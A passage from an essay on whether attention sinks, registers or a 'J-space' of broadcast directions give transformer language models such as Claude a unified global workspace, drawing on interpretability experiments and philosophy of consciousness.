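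The physical criterion could also wrongly count a single conversation as not unified, merely because of the hardware it runs on. Large models often run on several processors, each with its own copy of the residual stream. One conversation would then have several physically distinct copies of its first-position vector, and different heads would read from different copies.

A better reply is that a sink unifies only the positions within one sequence. This gives the right answer for the two conversations, but the unity is then explained by the other connections in the sequence. If a causal model's mask let each token attend only to the BOS token and itself, the attention map could still show a perfect hub, with every position sending nearly all of its attention to the first. Yet no token could obtain any information about another, so the tokens would be as isolated as separate conversations.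 With the ordinary mask, later tokens can read earlier ones directly, and they could still do so if the sink sent nothing.

### Common input and integration

The counterexample depends on the difference between common input and integration. People who listen to the same weather forecast have a common input, which may make their plans for the day correlated. But no listener learns from the forecast what another listener knows. Integration requires information from different places to come together where a process can use the combination.

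A small example makes the difference measurable. Position P holds the result of one fair coin toss, $a$, position Q holds the result of another, $b$, and a source S holds the result of a third, $c$. The task is to determine whether $a$ and $b$ match, which requires both results.

| Connection | What P knows | What Q knows | Can either tell whether *a* and *b* match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S sends both the same constant | *a* | *b* | No |
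| S sends both its own result | *a*, *c* | *b*, *c* | No |
| S gathers *a* and *b*, then sends them to both | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | Yes, both can |
| No S, but Q reads P directly | *a* | *a*, *b* | Yes, Q can |

In the second row, P and Q share one bit of information, and S broadcasts real content. Each can still only guess the answer and is right half the time. In the fourth row there is no hub, but Q can answer. So a source can have many readers without integrating anything, and integration can occur without a hub.

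In *What Is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003), Tim Bayne and David Chalmers draw a related distinction between access unity and phenomenal unity. Two states are access-unified if a subject has access to their contents together, for example for reasoning or report. They are phenomenally unified if there is something it is like to have both at once. Workspace unity concerns access, so evidence about it doesn't settle whether a system has any experience, unified or not.

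Access unity requires contents to be accessible together, not just separately. Bayne and Chalmers discuss George Sperling's experiments, in which people who briefly saw a grid of letters could report whichever row a tone indicated immediately afterwards, but not the whole grid. The conjunction of all the rows was inaccessible even though each row was accessible. The same could happen in a transformer if some heads could read one hub and other heads another, and no later computation used both.

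Murray Shanahan's idea of a connective core comes closer to what a hub would need. *The Brain's Connective Core and Its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012) describes a set of highly connected brain regions that are also densely connected to one another. Influence from many processes enters this core and spreads out from it, which allows processes that don't usually work together to form a coalition. The first position of a causal language model can influence later positions but can't receive influence from them. Shanahan's core is also a network of many regions, so his account doesn't favour a single point over a distributed system.

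### Designs with an explicit shared workspace

A transformer can have a workspace by design. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, from 2021, Anirudh Goyal and colleagues give a network a small set of memory slots and make its specialists communicate through them. In their transformer version, the positions are the specialists. Let $X$ hold the vectors at all positions and $M$ the vectors in the slots. Without some details, each exchange has two steps:

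$$M' = \mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{(MW_q)(XW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)XW_v, \qquad X' = X + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XU_q)(M'U_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)M'U_v$$

In the first step, positions compete to write to the slots, and $\mathrm{softmax}_k$ keeps only the $k$ strongest candidates for each slot. In the second step, every position reads from the updated slots. The $W$ and $U$ matrices are learned. With 1,000 positions and eight slots, the two steps compute 16,000 attention scores, while ordinary attention between all pairs of positions computes a million.

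This design meets the conditions missing from the argument from hubs. The slots replace direct attention between positions, so content has to pass through them. Contents compete to enter the few slots. All positions read the same slots, so contributions from different positions can come together there. A single workspace can therefore consist of eight slots, and having only one register doesn't guarantee a workspace.

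Adding a register to an ordinary vision transformer changes much less. Patches can still attend to one another, so they can communicate without the register. Registers gather information about the image, but in the models that Parodi and colleagues tested, registers from another image worked almost as well as the image's own. The separate pathway that Fesser and colleagues added to their toy model is closer to Goyal and colleagues' design, because it pools content and sends the result to every position without using a token as a sink.

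### Broadcast by directions and heads

The most detailed evidence for a workspace that emerged in training comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

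Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at position $t$, and the average covers 1,000 texts and all pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and call the set of vectors that combine a few of these directions the J-space. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

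The averaging separates a general disposition to mention a concept from the way one text uses it. For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" leads the model to represent "spider" in its middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers tested broadcasting by making the same swap in prompts with different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes four questions about France. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended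 answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Nearly all the country swaps worked at normal strength, but none of the number swaps did.

Anthropic infers that the four computations read from one shared representation, because if each had its own copy, the edit would have changed at most one answer. That inference is sound if the copies have different formats. But the researchers made the edit at every position across a range of layers, so it would also have replaced multiple copies of "France" stored at different positions in the same format. The result is therefore strong evidence for a shared format but weaker evidence for a single stored copy.

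Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights to see how J-space content spreads through the layers. They fed individual directions into the next layer's feed-forward block and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. In the first third of the network, J-lens directions had about the same effect as random ones. In the middle layers, their effect was up to about 10 times as large. The directions that individual neurons write to stayed near the random level throughout.

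To study how workspace content spreads between positions, the researchers scored each attention head in the workspace layers (roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth) on how strongly its value and output matrices transmit J-lens directions and whether each direction stays recognisable. They called the top 1% of heads the broadcast heads and set their outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

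| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 25 strongest J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, in the most affected middle layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept, normally 0.54 | 0.09 | Not reduced |

For the last row, the researchers added a concept's direction to the user's message and asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. To report the concept, Claude has to move it from the message to the position where it writes the answer. The drop from 0.54 to 0.09 suggests that a small set of heads does much of this transfer.

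As in similar experiments on sinks and registers, setting a head's output to zero also removes any constant it supplies, and the random heads don't control for that. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from a run with a different injected concept would be a stronger test. Still, removing the heads had little effect on ordinary next-token predictions, so it probably didn't just disable the model.

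In this research, "hub" therefore refers to the J-space, not to a token that other positions attend to. A sink shows up in the attention weights, which depend on queries and keys, whereas Gurnee and colleagues selected broadcast heads by what the heads' value and output matrices would carry from any position. They also found that J-lens directions align much more strongly with value and output matrices than with query and key matrices, so attention mostly moves J-space content, which to a lesser degree also affects where attention goes.

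The paper and its appendices don't mention attention sinks. The most relevant passage, in the appendices, discusses which positions to include when averaging the J-lens. The researchers considered leaving out positions with unusually long vectors and the first several positions of each text, both of which are likely to include sinks. Leaving out the first positions didn't meaningfully improve the lens. This suggests that they can find the J-space without relying on the usual sink, but it doesn't show what sinks contribute to the model.

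Sinks could support this kind of broadcasting without taking part in it. A broadcast head could attend mostly to a sink whose value vector is near zero until it has content to relay. This is a conjecture, because nobody has reported how often Claude's broadcast heads attend to a sink.

A few results suggest that punctuation holds the kind of content a hub would need. In one experiment, Claude read that its last choice had made it either happy or sad, then had to decide whether to choose the same option again. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the first case and "switch" in the second. Swapping the directions for these words between the two prompts reversed the choice. The full stop therefore held a conclusion drawn from the preceding text. The experiment doesn't show whether that full stop was a sink, or whether many other positions read the conclusion from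 it.

### One workspace or one at every position

The counterexample about conversations also applies to the J-space. Its directions come from the model's weights, so both they and the broadcast heads are the same in every conversation. Using the same directions doesn't give two conversations a shared workspace, just as speaking French doesn't give two strangers shared thoughts. A common format makes integration possible, but integration occurs only where heads move content between positions in the same conversation.

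It is harder to say whether the J-space within a conversation is one workspace spread over many positions or many small, connected workspaces. Gurnee and colleagues refer to a "per-token-position workspace". Each position has its own J-space contents, but later positions can retrieve what earlier ones computed.

In a relevant experiment, they asked Claude to copy a sentence while thinking about two other things, then checked which contents appeared among the top 10 J-lens words at each token. The control figure shows how often the second content would have appeared at the same tokens if the two tasks had been independent.

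| Tasks in mind | Chance that both appeared at a token where one did | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and an arithmetic problem | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts appeared at the same token almost as often as chance predicts, but a concept and the answer to the arithmetic problem mostly appeared at different tokens. In one example, words for fruit appeared at the token "ook" in "crookedly", and the computed answer appeared at "on". The arithmetic answer still reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when Claude did only the arithmetic.

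If positions are like places in a brain, this result looks like two stores with different contents, connected by attention. But Claude writes its tokens one after another, so positions are also like moments, and the result then looks like one workspace switching between two tasks, as a person might. The experiment can't distinguish these descriptions, because both predict that the contents will differ between tokens. The comparison with moments would be less natural in a similar experiment on a prompt, because a model computes all of a prompt's positions in parallel.

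A commentary by the consciousness researchers Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separates the possible conclusions more carefully. It appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set.** Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
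- **Privileged stream.** These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what its contents affect.
- **Workspace in the full sense.** The stream also connects specialised modules, has a limited capacity and sends its contents to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues find strong support for a privileged set but only suggestive evidence for a stream. They illustrate the gap with a deliberately artificial case, in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. Both groups might show up in the J-lens yet have little influence on each other, so the set would lack unity. This would be hard to detect with the J-lens alone, because the method selects directions by their effect on later words, whether or not they work together.

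They judge the evidence from the broadcast heads "inconclusive at present". Each head's score is an average over J-lens directions, so a head might relay only a fragment of the J-space, or relay it imprecisely. If one head carried mostly numbers and another mostly names, the heads as a group would look specialised for the J-space but would not give it a common channel. Researchers could test this by measuring which concepts each head relays and whether the same recipients get all of them.

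The limited capacity of the J-space is better evidence for unity, but it is also incomplete. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space at any comma held only about six of the words read so far across the workspace layers, and one or two in a single layer. When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals soon disappeared from the J-space. Competition for a common store would produce this pattern. However, the J-lens has directions only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss part of what the model holds at the same time. The results also concern competition within one position, so they don't show whether contents at different positions compete.

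Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. In his contribution to the collection, he accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results but takes no strong position on whether it is analogous to a global workspace.

### What Dehaene and Naccache require

In their commentary on the research, Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels between the J-space and the neuronal workspace. Both have limited capacity, make their contents available for report, and are connected to many other processes. They also stress that Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a model that nobody had designed to contain a workspace, unlike networks with a built-in one.

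Dehaene and Naccache also list several differences. The brain sustains workspace contents through recurrent loops, while a transformer processes each input in one pass through its layers. Successive layers, and the tokens a model writes and then reads again, may partly make up for the lack of loops. Content enters the brain's workspace through ignition, a sudden change in which one interpretation spreads widely and its rivals fade. In Claude, an artificial mixture of two country names produced a mixed representation in early layers and a sharp choice between the two from about 38% of the depth onward. Dehaene and Naccache count this as evidence of a similar transition, but they leave open whether Claude's capacity limits resemble the brain's.

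In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, the brain's workspace neurons are spread over much of the cortex, so a workspace does not need a single location. In Claude, the J-space doesn't even have dedicated units, since its directions use the same parts of the network as other content. Dehaene and Naccache regard such implementation details as "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing. Their theory therefore gives no reason to look for the workspace at the BOS token, a register or any other particular position.

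Global workspace theory requires contents to be globally available, but it allows a system to lack unity. Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a suitably partitioned model could host two J-spaces that occasionally disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. In such patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. A lack of communication would divide the two J-spaces, rather than a difference in location. The two halves of a model could share a BOS token and a full set of J-lens directions and still hold different answers to the same question.

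Researchers could look for partial divisions of this kind in an ordinary model. They might replace "France" with "China" at only some positions, or only in the outputs of some broadcast heads, and then ask for the capital, the language and the currency. If all the answers matched the same country, the model would have resolved the conflict before using the content. If it gave Beijing as the capital and French as the language, different computations would be using conflicting information. However, a mixed result might also occur because the partial edit was too weak to affect some answers.

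### If hubs are real, and if they are not

A hub position in a transformer would be a place where contents from many positions could meet before spreading to others. That would support integration, which a common source alone does not. Workspace unity would still depend on whether contents compete for the hub and whether the model has a second hub or other routes that bypass it. Large bidirectional models are the most likely to have such a hub, but the evidence from them so far includes an update that is largely the same for every image.

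If no transformer has a hub position, the first premise of the argument from hubs is false, but a transformer could still have a unified workspace. It could integrate content through direct attention, as Q did with the coins, or spread it over several slots that all positions share. It could also use a common set of directions and a few heads that relay them, as Claude appears to do.
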